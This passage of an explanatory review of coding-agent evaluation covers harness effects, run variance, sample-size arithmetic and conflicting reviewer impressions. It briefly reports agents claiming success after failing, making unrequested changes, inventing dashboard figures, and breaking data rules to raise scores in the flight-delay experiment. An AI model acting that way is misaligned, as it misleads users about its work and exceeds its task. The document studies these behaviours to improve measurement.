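| Ran out of turns | 1, 8 | No turn limit | 6, 6 |

With the same model, pass rates differed between harnesses by at most 8 points, or four tasks, and chance could account for most of the differences. Vats and Golev argue that each harness has its own pattern of failure, which recurs with both models. The evidence is strongest for the OpenHands SDK, the only harness that accepted wrong solutions as finished. Goose and OpenCode look more alike, since reasoning failures were the most common kind in both.

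OpenCode's reported token use per solved task was about 40 times Goose's, but this ratio is probably an overestimate. Goose's figures imply about 13,500 tokens per attempt with Qwen, or around 750 for each of 18 turns. A harness that sends the whole conversation at every turn would normally use far more, so Goose's counter may have left out repeated input. Vats and Golev acknowledge that Goose reports tokens differently but consider the ratio sound. OpenCode and the OpenHands SDK, which report tokens the same way, differ by less than a factor of two.

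HarnessTax, a 2026 study by Pan and colleagues, also found that the harness affects cost far more than success. According to a summary by Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, the study paired seven models with Claude Code, Codex and pi on samples of 30 tasks from SWE-bench Lite and Terminal-Bench 2.0, with three attempts at each task. The best pairing solved 97.8% of its SWE-bench attempts, so a better harness could hardly have improved the strongest models' success rate there.

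Liu and Han provide the most careful test so far, because they also repeated runs without changing anything to measure how much outcomes vary on their own. They ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode. On 45 hard SWE-bench Verified tasks, switching the harness changed 13% of outcomes, the same share as rerunning the same harness, while switching the model changed 26%. No harness was consistently best, and on a larger set of tasks, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by only 0.2 points on average across four models.

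Costs varied more, but not for every model. With Claude Opus 5.5, the most expensive harness cost only 8% more than the cheapest. With GLM-5.3-Flash, a solved task cost about three times as much in Claude Code as in OpenCode. A harness with short instructions can also be expensive if the model needs more steps. DeepSeek-V4-Flash used more tokens in mini-SWE-agent, which has short instructions, than in any other harness tested. It took 141 steps there, compared with 104 in Claude Code.

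Dan and colleagues got a similar result running three open-weight models in three harnesses on the repaired SWE-bench Pro. The task accounted for 32% of the variance in outcomes, the model for 2.7% and the harness for 0.3%. The model and harness shares are small because the total includes variance from task differences and luck, which Bulut's total leaves out. The model still accounted for about nine times as much variance as the harness, which counts against Zhang and colleagues' claim, at least for fixing bugs with well-known harnesses.

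Other kinds of work may depend more on the harness. Scale AI's SWE Atlas has 284 tasks in which agents answer questions about a codebase, write missing tests or reorganise code. Siegel (2026) reports in *SWE Atlas is Complete* that models in Claude Code and Codex did 1.5 to 2 times as much exploring, searching and running of code as the same models in a generic harness. They also scored "noticeably higher", though Siegel doesn't say by how much. This is plausible for tasks that reward thorough investigation. On a bug with one correct fix, extra searching may lead the model to the same fix. Liu and Han found that a model edited about the same files when the harness changed as when the test was simply repeated.

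*Zero2Repo* (2026), which asks agents to build whole projects, also reports larger effects. GPT-6 Astra solved 15 of 17 tasks in Codex and 12 in OpenCode, and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 14 in one harness and 11 in another. But each model ran only once per task in each harness. Astra's results differed on five tasks, with four solved only in Codex and one only in OpenCode, and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven more than a third of the time.

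The largest effects mostly involve weaker models or unfamiliar tools. In *Harness-Bench*, Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026) found that weaker models were more sensitive to the harness. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) describes Polar, a system that trains a model through an existing harness. One model gained 22.6 points from training in Codex, but only 0.6 points in Qwen Code, the harness made for it. The model may already have been able to use Qwen Code but had to learn Codex. If so, effects specific to a model-harness pair could grow as developers train their models on their own products. Ge and colleagues warn that their simple sum may then stop working.

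### Fixed, native or crossed?

A tester can respond to all this in three ways.

| Design | Question it answers | Whom it can treat unfairly |
|---|---|---|
| Every model in one fixed harness | Which model does best with these tools? | Models trained to use other tools |
| Each model in its native harness | Which product works best? | Models whose developers sell a weak harness or none |
| Several models, each in several harnesses (crossed) | What does each part contribute, and does the ranking hold in other harnesses? | Harnesses that the tester connects badly, and products built for one model |

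A fixed harness can compare models fairly, at least when the differences between them are large. Terminal-Bench's creators ran many models in their own harness, Terminus 2. Bulut estimated the effects of 25 models without using any of those runs, and the estimates correlated at .95 with the models' abilities in Terminus 2. Native harnesses don't always help much. In *Self-Programmed Execution for Language-Model Agents* (2026), GPT-5.4 solved 168 of 300 SWE-bench Lite tasks in mini-swe-agent and 172 in Codex, its native harness. Still, a fixed harness could hide a real strength that a product has on tasks like those in SWE Atlas.

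Testing a model in its native harness suits buyers, but that harness isn't necessarily the best one for the model. In *AgentSWE* (2026), GPT-5.5 scored 21.8 in Codex, its native harness, and 42.8 in OpenCode on a task about translating scientific PDFs, although each figure comes from a single run.

The change of harness probably isn't the main reason Claude Fable 5.1 beat GPT-6 Astra on Real-SWE but lost to it on ExpertCrowd-SWE. Moving from native harnesses to a shared one would have to shift the gap between the models by 22 points to explain the reversal by itself. On Liu and Han's larger set of tasks, Opus 5.5's score varied by only about 2 points among three harnesses.

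A crossed design could test this. The smallest version would run both models in both Claude Code and Codex. If moving from Codex to Claude Code raised Fable's score by 6 points and lowered Astra's by 4, the pair effect would be the 10-point difference between those changes. Testing both models in one harness, or each model only in its native harness, can't measure this effect.

Testing every model in every harness takes more runs and creates more chances to make mistakes. Six models in five harnesses make 30 combinations, many of which nobody would use. Each harness also has to work properly with the benchmark. Liu and Han point out that one harness in *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one. A tester who tried only the minimal connection would have blamed the harness for a fault in the test. Even a careful test of this kind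 can miss moderate effects. *Harness or Model?* (2026) compares Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in native and neutral harnesses, but according to its plan, it could detect average gains of about 8 to 10 points and not smaller ones.

For most testers, the best compromise is to run every model in one fixed harness and also in its native one. Six models would then need 12 combinations instead of 30. *Harbor-Index* does this to choose difficult tasks, running three model families in both Terminus 2 and their own products. With this arrangement, testers can measure how much each product adds to its own model, but they can't tell whether Codex is a better harness than Claude Code, because each runs only its own developer's model. Bulut suggests running a few strong models in every new harness to find that out.

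### Placing a new agent with 25 tasks

Testers could more easily afford extra combinations if each one needed fewer tasks. Ge and colleagues estimate that an average run on SWE-bench Verified costs $350 to $500. Much of that money is spent on tasks whose result is easy to guess. If an agent has a 95% chance of solving a task, a pass reveals little about its ability. Under the formula, a task it has a 50% chance of solving is about five times as informative as one it has a 95% chance of solving.

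Adaptive testing uses this fact. The tester starts with an estimate of the agent's ability and picks the unused task whose difficulty is closest to it. A pass raises the estimate, a failure lowers it, and the tester picks the next task the same way. Bulut replayed this procedure on recorded results from the SWE-bench Verified runs, using task difficulties estimated from other runs.

| Tasks used | Adaptive choice: correlation with full-benchmark ability | Random choice |
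|---|---|---|
| 10 | .94 | .88 |
| 25 | .98 | .95 |
| 50 | .99 | .97 |

Ge and colleagues avoid running a few more tasks by starting from the known abilities of the model and the harness. Before the new model-harness pair had attempted any tasks, their estimate was as accurate as one based on about 10 random tasks. The starting point made little difference after roughly 40 tasks.

The correlation of .98 is so high partly because the agents range from nearly useless to very good. The pass rate that Bulut predicted from 25 adaptive tasks was still off by 3.2 points on average, which is more than the gap between many neighbouring agents on a leaderboard. Adaptive testing can show with few tasks that a new harness has ruined a model's performance, or that a cheap model belongs among the strong ones, but it can't show which of two leading agents is better.

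The procedure also relies on the old difficulty estimates being right. For a leading agent, it will favour hard tasks, and on SWE-bench Verified those include many with faulty tests. A model that remembers a fix from its training data will pass a task rated hard and look more able than it is. And because agents receive different tasks, testers can't compare them task by task. A fixed subset avoids that last problem, and *Claw-SWE-Bench* offers one with 80 of its 350 tasks, which costs about a quarter as much to run and closely matches the full benchmark's pass rates.

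## How many runs does it take to tell two agents apart?

On SWE-bench Verified, a tester needs about nine full runs of each agent to reliably detect a 2-point difference, and about 36 to detect a 1-point difference. An agent's score changes from run to run even when the tester changes nothing, often by as much as the gap between two leading agents. Many published comparisons use one or a few runs.

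Jarmak gives a small example in which one set-up led another by 0.054 on five tasks scored from 0 to 1. The entire lead came from a single task, where the advantage was 0.3 points. After three runs of each set-up, the lead had shrunk to 0.0035 and the advantage on that task had vanished.

### Why the same agent gets different results

At each step, a language model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software running it picks a token at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0, the software always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt should always produce the same text.

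A model often gives different outputs for the same prompt, even when it is set to always pick the most likely token. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this mainly to changes in how busy the server is. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of a calculation can affect the rounding. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server processes several customers' requests together, and the size of that batch can change the order in which it adds numbers. Other people's requests can therefore slightly shift the probabilities, which can change the model's choice when two tokens are almost equally likely.

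The agent's environment also varies between runs. For example, a command may time out on a busy machine, and the model then has to handle an error message.

Small differences between runs can grow because everything the model writes becomes part of its next prompt. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 in which the agent had to add a method to Django's `Paginator` class. Both runs began with the same 93 tokens, but then one proposed to search for the class and the other to check Django's source code. The first run searched a single file, put the method in the wrong place and broke the file's syntax. The second searched a whole folder, found the right place and solved the task. One pair of runs can't prove that the early wording decided the outcome, but it shows how runs can diverge.

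Setting the temperature to 0 isn't a good way to make runs more consistent. In Bjarnason and colleagues' tests, it never reduced the variation between runs, and in one harness it lowered the pass rate of the model DeepSWE-preview from 31.4% to 20.4%. A tester who changes the temperature is also measuring a different agent from the one people use.

### How far a score can move

Bjarnason and colleagues tested three open-weight models in two harnesses at two temperatures. They ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, which produced 60,000 trajectories. The best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the combination. Qwen3-32B in the harness R2E-Gym, for example, scored from 21.4% to 26.4%.

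Those ranges compare the highest-scoring run with the lowest-scoring one. The standard deviation, which better shows how much ordinary runs vary, was between 0.7 and 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, two randomly chosen runs of the same agent differ by about 1.7 points on average.

An agent's overall score can stay nearly the same from run to run while its results on individual tests change. In *AgentLens* (2026), GLM-5.1's score on a 100-point quality index had a standard deviation of only 0.94 across five runs. But 16 of the 32 test cases passed in some runs and failed in others, while 15 passed every time and one failed every time.

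The models in these two studies are weaker than today's leaders, and stronger models don't all vary by the same amount. In *EvoWeb*, Nukrai, Alon and colleagues (2026) had agents extend web applications through ten successive requests. Over three runs, the standard deviation on a 100-point scale was 0.4 points for Claude Fable 5, 0.7 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 2.3 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 2.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Three runs give only a rough estimate, but testers can't assume that one agent's variation applies to another. Nukrai and colleagues declined to rank Fable 5 above Kimi K3, which trailed it by one point.

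Some comparisons exaggerate how hard it is to tell agents apart. *Harness-IF* (2026), a test of how well coding agents follow instructions, reports that an agent's result on a single item typically ranged over 15.6 points across three rounds, more than the 13.7 points between the top and bottom of the leaderboard. A result on one item varies more than an average over many, so this doesn't mean the whole ranking is random. The variation is still a good reason to pool the rounds, as the researchers did.

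### Solving a task once and solving it every time

Repeated runs also show whether an agent is dependable. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If an agent makes m attempts at a task and c of them succeed, the estimates for that task are:

pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and is zero if b is larger than a. The benchmark's score is the average over all tasks. When k is 1, both formulas reduce to c/m, the ordinary pass rate.

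Suppose an agent solves a task in three of ten attempts. There are 252 ways to choose five of those attempts, and 21 of them contain only failures. Pass@5 is therefore 1 − 21/252, or about 92%. Pass^5 is zero, because no set of five attempts contains five successes.

DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym had a pass@1 of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. In a typical set of five attempts, it would solve 15.5% of the tasks every time, miss 47.1% every time and get mixed results on the other 37.4%. If it had a 34.4% chance of solving each task, pass@5 would have been about 88% and pass^5 about 0.5%. The actual figures are much closer together because the agent solves some tasks almost every time and others almost never.

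Pass^5 matters more than pass@5 for an agent that works unsupervised. Opus 5.5 and Astra had statistically tied average scores on ExpertCrowd-SWE, but they rank in opposite orders on these two measures.

### Calculating the number of runs

Suppose a tester runs each of two agents n times on the same benchmark and compares their average scores. Let σ be the standard deviation of a single run and δ the true gap between the agents. Averaging n runs divides the variance by n, and subtracting one average from the other adds their variances. The standard error of the measured gap is therefore:

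SE = √(2σ²/n)

At the usual 5% significance level, the tester accepts a gap as real only if it is larger than 1.96 standard errors. If the agents are in fact equally good, this produces a false alarm 5% of the time. But if the true gap is exactly 1.96 standard errors, the measured gap will fall short about half the time. To detect it 80% of the time, the tester needs a true gap that is another 0.84 standard errors larger:

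δ = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(2σ²/n)

Solving for n gives the number of runs per agent:

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²σ²/δ²

With σ at 1.5 points and a gap of 2 points, n is 8.8, so the tester needs nine runs of the whole benchmark. Halving the gap quadruples n, so a 1-point gap gives 35.3, or 36 runs. The table uses the lowest, median and highest standard deviations that Bjarnason and colleagues observed.

| True gap | Runs per agent, σ = 0.7 | σ = 1.5 | σ = 1.8 |
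|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 | 36 | 51 |
| 2 points | 2 | 9 | 13 |
| 5 points | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Ge and colleagues estimated that one run of SWE-bench Verified costs $350 to $500. At that price, running each agent nine times would cost $6,300 to $9,000 in total, and running each 36 times would cost $25,200 to $36,000.

The smallest numbers in the table are too low, because the formula treats σ as known, and a tester can't estimate it well from one or two runs. Jarmak passes on advice from reinforcement-learning research to estimate σ from at least 20 trial runs, more than many of the comparisons themselves would need.

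### More runs or more tasks

Even 36 runs would only show which agent is better at those 500 tasks. Most people also want to know which will be better at other tasks, and whether the result holds there depends on how well the benchmark represents those tasks.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, distinguishes between uncertainty due to repeated attempts and uncertainty due to the choice of tasks. Suppose one model gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right, another gets 52, and each gives the same answers every time. Repeating the test will always produce a 2-point gap, but a different 100 questions could easily reverse it.

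Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, puts both kinds of uncertainty into one formula:

Variance of the measured gap = (ω² + s²/K + r²/K) / N

N is the number of tasks and K is the number of attempts each agent makes at each task. ω² measures how much the true gap between the agents varies from task to task. The other two terms, s² and r², measure how much each agent's results vary when it repeats a task. More attempts reduce only those two terms, whereas more tasks reduce all three.

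Miller works through an example with 198 questions. The last two rows below extend it with the same formula.

| Tasks | Attempts per task | Attempts per agent | Smallest gap detectable 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 198 | 1 | 198 | 13.2 points |
| 198 | 10 | 1,980 | 7.5 points |
| 198 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 6.6 points |
| 1,980 | 1 | 1,980 | 4.2 points |

For the same number of attempts, new tasks are therefore better than repeats, but they take far more work to create. Each FrontierCode task took 40 hours or more, and at that rate the extra 1,782 tasks would take over 71,000 hours.

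Repeats help most when the two agents are alike. Wang compared two models trained from the same starting point on SWE-bench Verified and found that variation between attempts contributed about six times as much standard error as the choice of tasks. Averaging 36 attempts would reduce the total error to about a quarter of its single-attempt level. Agents from different companies probably differ more from task to task, so repeats would stop helping sooner. Still, Wang found that on many benchmarks variation between attempts is usually the larger source of error, which makes a few repeats worthwhile in most comparisons.

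Readers who have only the published scores can use Wang's rule of thumb. If both agents attempt each of N tasks once and score about p, the standard error of the gap between their scores is roughly √(p(1 − p)/N). For two agents near 80% on 500 tasks, that is 1.8 points, so a gap under about 3.5 points could be due to chance.

Published margins of error can be narrower than this because they leave out the uncertainty from the choice of tasks. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* lists Fable 5 in Claude Code at 83.8%, plus or minus 2.3, and GPT-5.5 in Codex at 83.2%, plus or minus 2.2. Those scores are too close to separate the two agents, even with the narrower margins. Wang also criticises the Terminal-Bench researchers for measuring only the variation between runs. Such margins apply to repeats of the same 89 tasks, and the agents could differ more, in either direction, on a user's own work.

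### A reviewer with 60 tasks

Suppose a reviewer gives each of 60 tasks to both agents several times. For each task, the reviewer averages each agent's results and subtracts one average from the other. This paired comparison removes much of the variation caused by task difficulty, because a hard task tends to lower both agents' scores.

Say the 60 differences have a standard deviation of 0.30, where a difference of 1 means one agent always succeeded and the other always failed. The standard error is 0.30/√60, or 0.039, and multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of plus or minus 7.6 points. If the reviewer measures a 5-point lead, the true gap could plausibly range from a 2.6-point deficit to a 12.6-point lead.

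Narrowing the margin to 3 points would take (1.96 × 0.30/0.03)², or about 384 tasks. Even then, the reviewer would detect a true 3-point gap only about half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take 784 tasks, and adaptive task selection can't separate agents whose scores are that close. With 60 tasks, the smallest gap the reviewer can detect 80% of the time is about 11 points.

Without pairing, the margin would be much wider. If each agent's scores had a standard deviation of 0.40 across tasks, and the reviewer compared the two averages as though they came from unrelated tasks, the margin would be plus or minus 14.3 points.

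A standard deviation of 0.30 is also hard to achieve with one attempt per task, because the agents would have to get different results on only about 9% of the tasks. When Liu and Han reran the same agents on hard tasks, 13% of the outcomes changed.

If each agent attempted each task once, the reviewer can use McNemar's test, which counts only the tasks that one agent solved and the other failed. Suppose that, out of 60 tasks, agent A alone solved eight and agent B alone solved two. Agent A leads by 10 percentage points, but two equally good agents would produce a split at least that uneven about 11% of the time. A split of nine to one would happen only about 2% of the time.

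Reviewers can easily overestimate how much evidence they have. Five attempts at each of 60 tasks do not give 300 independent results, so Miller advises averaging the attempts at each task first. Tasks from the same project may also be related. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that accounting for this kind of grouping tripled the standard error.

The two agents must also start with the same code. A review of one of Jarmak's own designs found that one system would have received a modified copy of the code and the other the original, under the same task name. Subtracting one system's results from the other's wouldn't have removed the effect of task difficulty, because the tasks were different.

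### One task, repeated 52 times

Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka took the opposite approach and repeated one task many times. In each run, an agent could run up to 40 experiments to improve the flight-delay program, which predicted whether US flights would leave at least 15 minutes late. The researchers then scored the finished program on a million flights that no agent had seen. The score is the chance that the program rates a late flight as more likely to be late than an on-time one, so guessing would score 0.5. The original program scored 0.7148.

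The main experiment combined three harnesses (pi, OpenCode and Hermes) with two open-weight models and ran each of the six pairings 52 times. Among runs that followed the task's data rules, the pairings' average scores ranged from 0.7361 to 0.7456. That spread of 0.0095 was smaller than the typical standard deviation between runs of the same pairing, which was 0.0107.

The researchers used these results to calculate how often a smaller test would have been wrong. For each pair of harnesses with the same model, they compared every possible choice of three runs from each. The weaker harness came out ahead in 28% to 44% of the comparisons, depending on the pair, while a coin toss would pick it 50% of the time.

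They also tried a larger model in the same three harnesses, again with 52 runs of each. By nearly the same sample-size formula as above, the gaps they observed would take quite different numbers of runs to detect.

| Comparison | Gap in score | Runs of each |
|---|---|---|
| Larger model or smaller model | 0.0091 | 21 |
| Best or worst harness with the larger model | 0.0067 | 39 |
| Best or worst harness with the smaller model | 0.0039 | 113 |

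After about 150 runs of each model, it was beyond reasonable doubt that the larger one was better. But someone who ran each model once would have preferred the smaller one 28% of the time.

A few runs are enough to show a very large difference. The more than twentyfold cost gap between Claude Code and pi with the same model was measured with only three runs of each, but even the cheapest Claude Code run, at $1.21, cost 11 times as much as the most expensive pi run. If the hosting service had cached as much of Claude Code's input as of pi's, a Claude Code run would have cost about $0.20. Caching worked normally for Claude Code with two other models on the same service, so a user can't assume that the twentyfold gap applies elsewhere.

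### Getting a better program without ranking the agents

Three runs are too few to rank the harnesses, but enough to get a better program. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka simulated making three attempts and keeping the best one that followed the rules, the median score rose by 0.0081, almost as much as the 0.0095 gap between the worst and best pairings. A user could therefore gain nearly as much by running an average pairing three times as by finding the best pairing and running it once.

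Choosing one good program is easier than ranking the agents because the user can measure each program accurately. Scores on the 100,000 labelled flights that the agents had for checking their work put the finished programs in almost the same order as the hidden test did. Ranking the agents requires estimating what each would produce on average, and three programs aren't enough for that.

However, picking the highest score can mean picking a run that broke the data rules. Ten of the 312 runs in the main experiment did so, including the seven with the highest scores. Five trained on the labelled flights that were meant only for checking, and the other five calculated features from the whole batch of flights they were supposed to predict one by one. The best of the ten scored 0.8293, compared with 0.7695 for the best run that followed the rules. None of the ten had seen the hidden test, so some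 may really have made better predictions by using data they weren't allowed to use. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka recommend rejecting such runs before looking at the scores.

Much of the improvement was also specific to 2006, the year that both the checking data and the hidden test came from. On flights from 2007, the programs kept only a third of their gain over the original, and the benefit of choosing the best of three fell from 0.0081 to 0.0022.

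All these figures come from one task with a finely graded score. On ordinary coding tasks, a user who wants the best of several attempts depends on tests to identify it, and may pick the wrong one if the tests are weak.

### What extra runs can't fix

Repeating a test reduces random error, but not an error that affects every run in the same way. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* measured one such error by running the same Claude model in the same harness on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with six limits on computing resources. The pass rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limits than with the strictest.

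The strictest set-up treated the benchmark's recommended memory and processing power as a hard limit and killed a task's container as soon as it went over. These failures affected 5.8% of attempts. Raising the limit to three times the recommendation reduced them to 2.1%, but the pass rate hardly changed, because most of the killed attempts would have failed anyway. Above that level, the pass rate rose by almost 4 points while these failures fell by only 1.6, because the extra resources were now helping the agent solve tasks it couldn't solve before.

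For example, on a task that involves fitting a statistical model, some models start by installing a large set of data-science libraries, and under tight limits they run out of memory before writing any code. Others write the mathematics themselves with Python's standard library and need much less memory.

The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where the tasks need less computing power. Anthropic ran 227 tasks ten times each, and the score rose by 1.54 points when the agent had five times the memory. The company has also noticed pass rates changing with the time of day, possibly because its servers respond more slowly when busy, but it hasn't measured this. It suggests spreading runs over several days and being sceptical of leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the testers used matching set-ups.

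Terminal-Bench adopted Anthropic's method for version 4.0. Its maintainers ran the tasks with plenty of spare resources, chose limits that didn't affect the scores, and gave every task eight hours. Leading models now rarely run out of time.

Testing both agents on the same machine makes a comparison fairer, but the choice of machine can still favour one of them. A small machine favours agents that use few resources, while a large one favours agents that install heavy tools and run many tests. Reviewers should therefore set resource limits close to those users will have, and publish them with the score.

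## Why are differences in how agents work hard to put into words?

With enough runs, a tester can show that one agent solves more tasks than another. People who use agents all day also want to know how each one behaves, such as how much they will have to explain to it and what they will need to check afterwards. Reviewers try to describe this in prose, but their accounts often conflict, even when they tested the same model in the same week.

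### What reviewers wrote

Lambert compared the two February releases in Interconnects and found GPT-5.3-Codex slightly better at finding and fixing bugs but Claude Opus 4.6 easier to use. He felt he had to "babysit" Codex on routine work, such as cleaning up a branch (a separate line of work on the same code) and pushing the pull request. He trusted Claude to understand the context and generally get this right. Codex could skip files or put things in odd places, so he had to describe the job in more detail.

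In Interconnects' *GPT 5.4 is a big step for Codex*, he wrote that OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.4, followed instructions so precisely that he had to learn to prompt differently after so much time with Claude. He found that in some domains Claude has an excellent sense of what the user intends, while GPT-5.4 just does what the user says. He would choose Claude for work that needs more of an opinion, and GPT-5.4 for a long, very specific to-do list.

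Shipper (2026), in *GPT-5.3 Codex vs. Opus 4.6*, used a more structured method. He runs Every, a company that publishes newsletters and makes productivity apps. Every gives agents four standard build tasks, ranging from a landing page to an online shop, with one high-level prompt and no further help. Opus 4.6 scored 9.25 out of 10 and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 7.5. Both did well on the landing page. On the shop, Opus delivered all 11 features, while Codex produced a beautiful design with no checkout. Shipper concluded, much as Lambert did, that Opus works out what the user means, while Codex follows the request literally.

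In *Claude Opus 4.6 Escalates Things Quickly*, Zvi Mowshowitz collected other people's reactions instead. He includes every reaction he receives up to a certain volume, and beyond that he tries to keep the selection representative. The collection contains dozens of short reports, many of them contradictory. One user found the model worse at following long, complex instructions, and another replied that it had handled large tasks well. One stopped using it because it seemed less cheerful than earlier Claude models, while another still found it very pleasant to talk to.

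In *Astra for Coding*, the programmer Armin Ronacher (2026) describes reviewing GPT-6 Astra by leaving it alone for a weekend to build a version of Python with new language features. In 35 hours, it made 79 commits (saved sets of changes) and added a net 75,000 lines, at an API cost of about $1,200. He judged that none of it had any value, and he published samples of the code so readers could check for themselves. Some functions were called by number instead of by a meaningful name, as in `_task_accelerator[6](task)`, and many tests had almost no spaces or blank lines. He had since run into the same problems with Astra in ordinary programming.

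### Turning impressions into claims that could be wrong

Lambert wrote that GPT-5.4 felt more "right" than its predecessors, that GPT-5.3-Codex needed babysitting, and that Claude had the advantage in charm and perhaps taste. Nobody can check these judgements as they stand, so the versions below restate them as claims a tester could check.

| Judgement | An observable version |
|---|---|
| It feels right | In the first hour, a new user rarely has to undo an action, repeat a request or ask what a message means |
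| It needs babysitting | When a user describes ten routine jobs in one sentence each, at least three need a second message or leave files skipped or misplaced |
| It has taste | Maintainers who don't know which agent wrote a change accept it without asking for different names, structure or layout |

Counting undone actions and repeated requests is an observable way to judge whether an agent "feels right", but it leaves out enjoyment. Lambert rated GPT-5.4 above Claude for top-end coding, speed, context management and usage limits. He still started his day by opening Claude, because he enjoyed it a bit more in ways he said would never show up on benchmarks. A tester who relied on those counts might wrongly predict that he would switch to GPT-5.4.

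An agent's failure rate doesn't measure how much its user has to worry about its work. A user who can't predict which job will fail has to check all of them. Ronacher wrote that he now reviews Astra's work more closely because he has seen it commit bad code, and that he wouldn't want this even at a low failure rate. An agent that fails twice as often, but always on the same kind of job, could need less of his attention.

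The count also leaves out when the supervision happens. Lambert had to supervise Codex, but Shipper wrote that Opus needed watching because it sometimes reported success after failing or made changes nobody had requested. It's probably the case that Codex took more work before the job, in the form of detailed instructions, and Opus took more work after it, which would make the two accounts compatible.

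Acceptance by maintainers is a narrow measure of taste because it depends on who the maintainers are. Ronacher called much of Astra's code "objectively bad", then conceded that it might be good code for a project that only agents will read. A yes-or-no decision also doesn't show whether maintainers would copy a design or only tolerate it.

### The harness, the prompt and the user's habits

Reviewers usually write about "Claude" or "GPT" as if the behaviour belonged to the model. Ronacher saw Astra's subagents (copies of the agent that work on parts of a job) edit files with dense Python scripts in Codex, but in the pi harness Astra mostly used the editing tool. One user quoted by Mowshowitz thought Opus 4.6 went off track in Claude Code but couldn't tell whether to blame the model or the way it handed work to weaker models. Lambert found that both GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 often dropped items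 when he put several requests in one message, and he didn't know whether the model or the harness was responsible.

Prompting habits matter at least as much. Shipper acknowledges that Every's results may reflect the design of its tasks as much as the models' ability. The company wrote high-level prompts because it wanted to know which models can work things out on their own. Shipper found that Codex followed detailed specifications flawlessly but guessed or stalled without them.

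Suppose agent A completes 80% of jobs that a user describes in one line and 85% of those with a full specification, while agent B completes 60% and 90%. Agent A is then better for people who write one-line requests more than a fifth of the time, and agent B is better for people who write them less often. Two honest reviewers on opposite sides of that threshold would recommend different agents, and neither would learn from their own experience why they disagreed.

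According to Every's Kate Lee, the company's team was divided after comparing Claude Fable 5.1 with Astra in September.

### The same trait can help and harm

Differences between agents are hard to sum up in a single adjective because the same trait can help on one job and hurt on another. *The Coding Assistant Breakdown* (Kan, Nanos and Kruse, 2026) gives a clear example. Their research firm, SemiAnalysis, asked Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 to build a dashboard and gave them an existing one to follow, which had a homepage with links to every tab. Opus reproduced the homepage. GPT-5.5, working in Codex, left it out, presumably because nobody had explicitly asked for one. But GPT-5.5's data was much more accurate. Opus invented many of its figures and put Nvidia's chips in charts meant for TPUs, a different type of chip.

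A reader who needs correct numbers would prefer GPT-5.5's dashboard, and one who wants something to show a client that afternoon might start with Opus's. Some of the firm's engineers settled on Claude for planning and starting a project and Codex for solving the hard problems and fixing bugs.

Caution can also help or hurt. One engineer at SemiAnalysis praised Codex for reading a lot of code before changing any. Another thought GPT-5.5 changed too little, and the firm came to treat the words "narrow fix" in the model's output as a reason to double-check the work.

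Eagerness can also help or hurt, depending on the task. Opus 4.6 built a feature for one of Every's apps that the team had worked on intermittently for two months, apparently because of the same readiness to act that led it to make unrequested changes elsewhere. Ronacher was impressed when Astra persisted in reverse-engineering his robot vacuum cleaner, but much less so when it kept adding to a failing project until he switched it off.

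### Reviewers change while they test

A reviewer who has used Claude for months has learned what Claude needs to be told and what it will work out by itself. The same habits may produce poor prompts for another agent. Lambert noticed this with GPT-5.4. He also wrote that friends he trusted insisted GPT-5.3-Codex was slightly better, but that he hadn't been able to "unlock" it. He might have judged it differently if he had spent those months with Codex.

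Learning also makes the order of testing matter. If a reviewer tries agent A on Monday and agent B on Tuesday, B benefits from what the reviewer learned about the task on Monday. Reversing the order for half the tasks would balance this out, but it wouldn't remove the advantage a product gets from a reviewer's months of practice with it. A beginner's review avoids that advantage but describes a stage that most users soon leave behind.

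### One word, several meanings

Shipper recommended GPT-5.3-Codex for "steady, reliable autonomous execution", by which he meant it could work for long periods without dumb mistakes. But he also found that it needed direction and that Opus was better at exploring a vague goal by itself, so someone else could reasonably call Opus the more autonomous agent.

Astra worked on Ronacher's project for 35 hours without help, so it was autonomous in the sense of persistence, but it produced nothing he could use. Matthew Berman, another reviewer, asked it to build a clone of the game SimCity. According to his posts in Code Newsletter (2026), the agent ran for five days and still hadn't finished when he published a demo. A reader who sees "worked autonomously for five days" can't tell whether the job was very large or the agent failed to stop when it should have.

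"Opinionated" has caused similar confusion. Shipper and Parrott (2026) used it to describe GPT-5.4 in *Vibe Check*, but Lambert found the same model so literal that he took work requiring an opinion to Claude. GPT-5.4 won all of Every's planning tests. A model may well have firm views about how to plan a project and still follow a to-do list exactly, but readers can't tell from the word alone which of these the reviewer saw.

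### The behaviour changes before the words settle

The contrast between a literal Codex and an intuitive Claude lasted longer than most. Shipper and Lambert described it in February, Lambert described it again with GPT-5.4, and in April some SemiAnalysis engineers still complained that Codex took instructions too literally. They covered three OpenAI models in a row. The reports aren't fully independent, since reviewers read one another, but they came from people doing different kinds of work.

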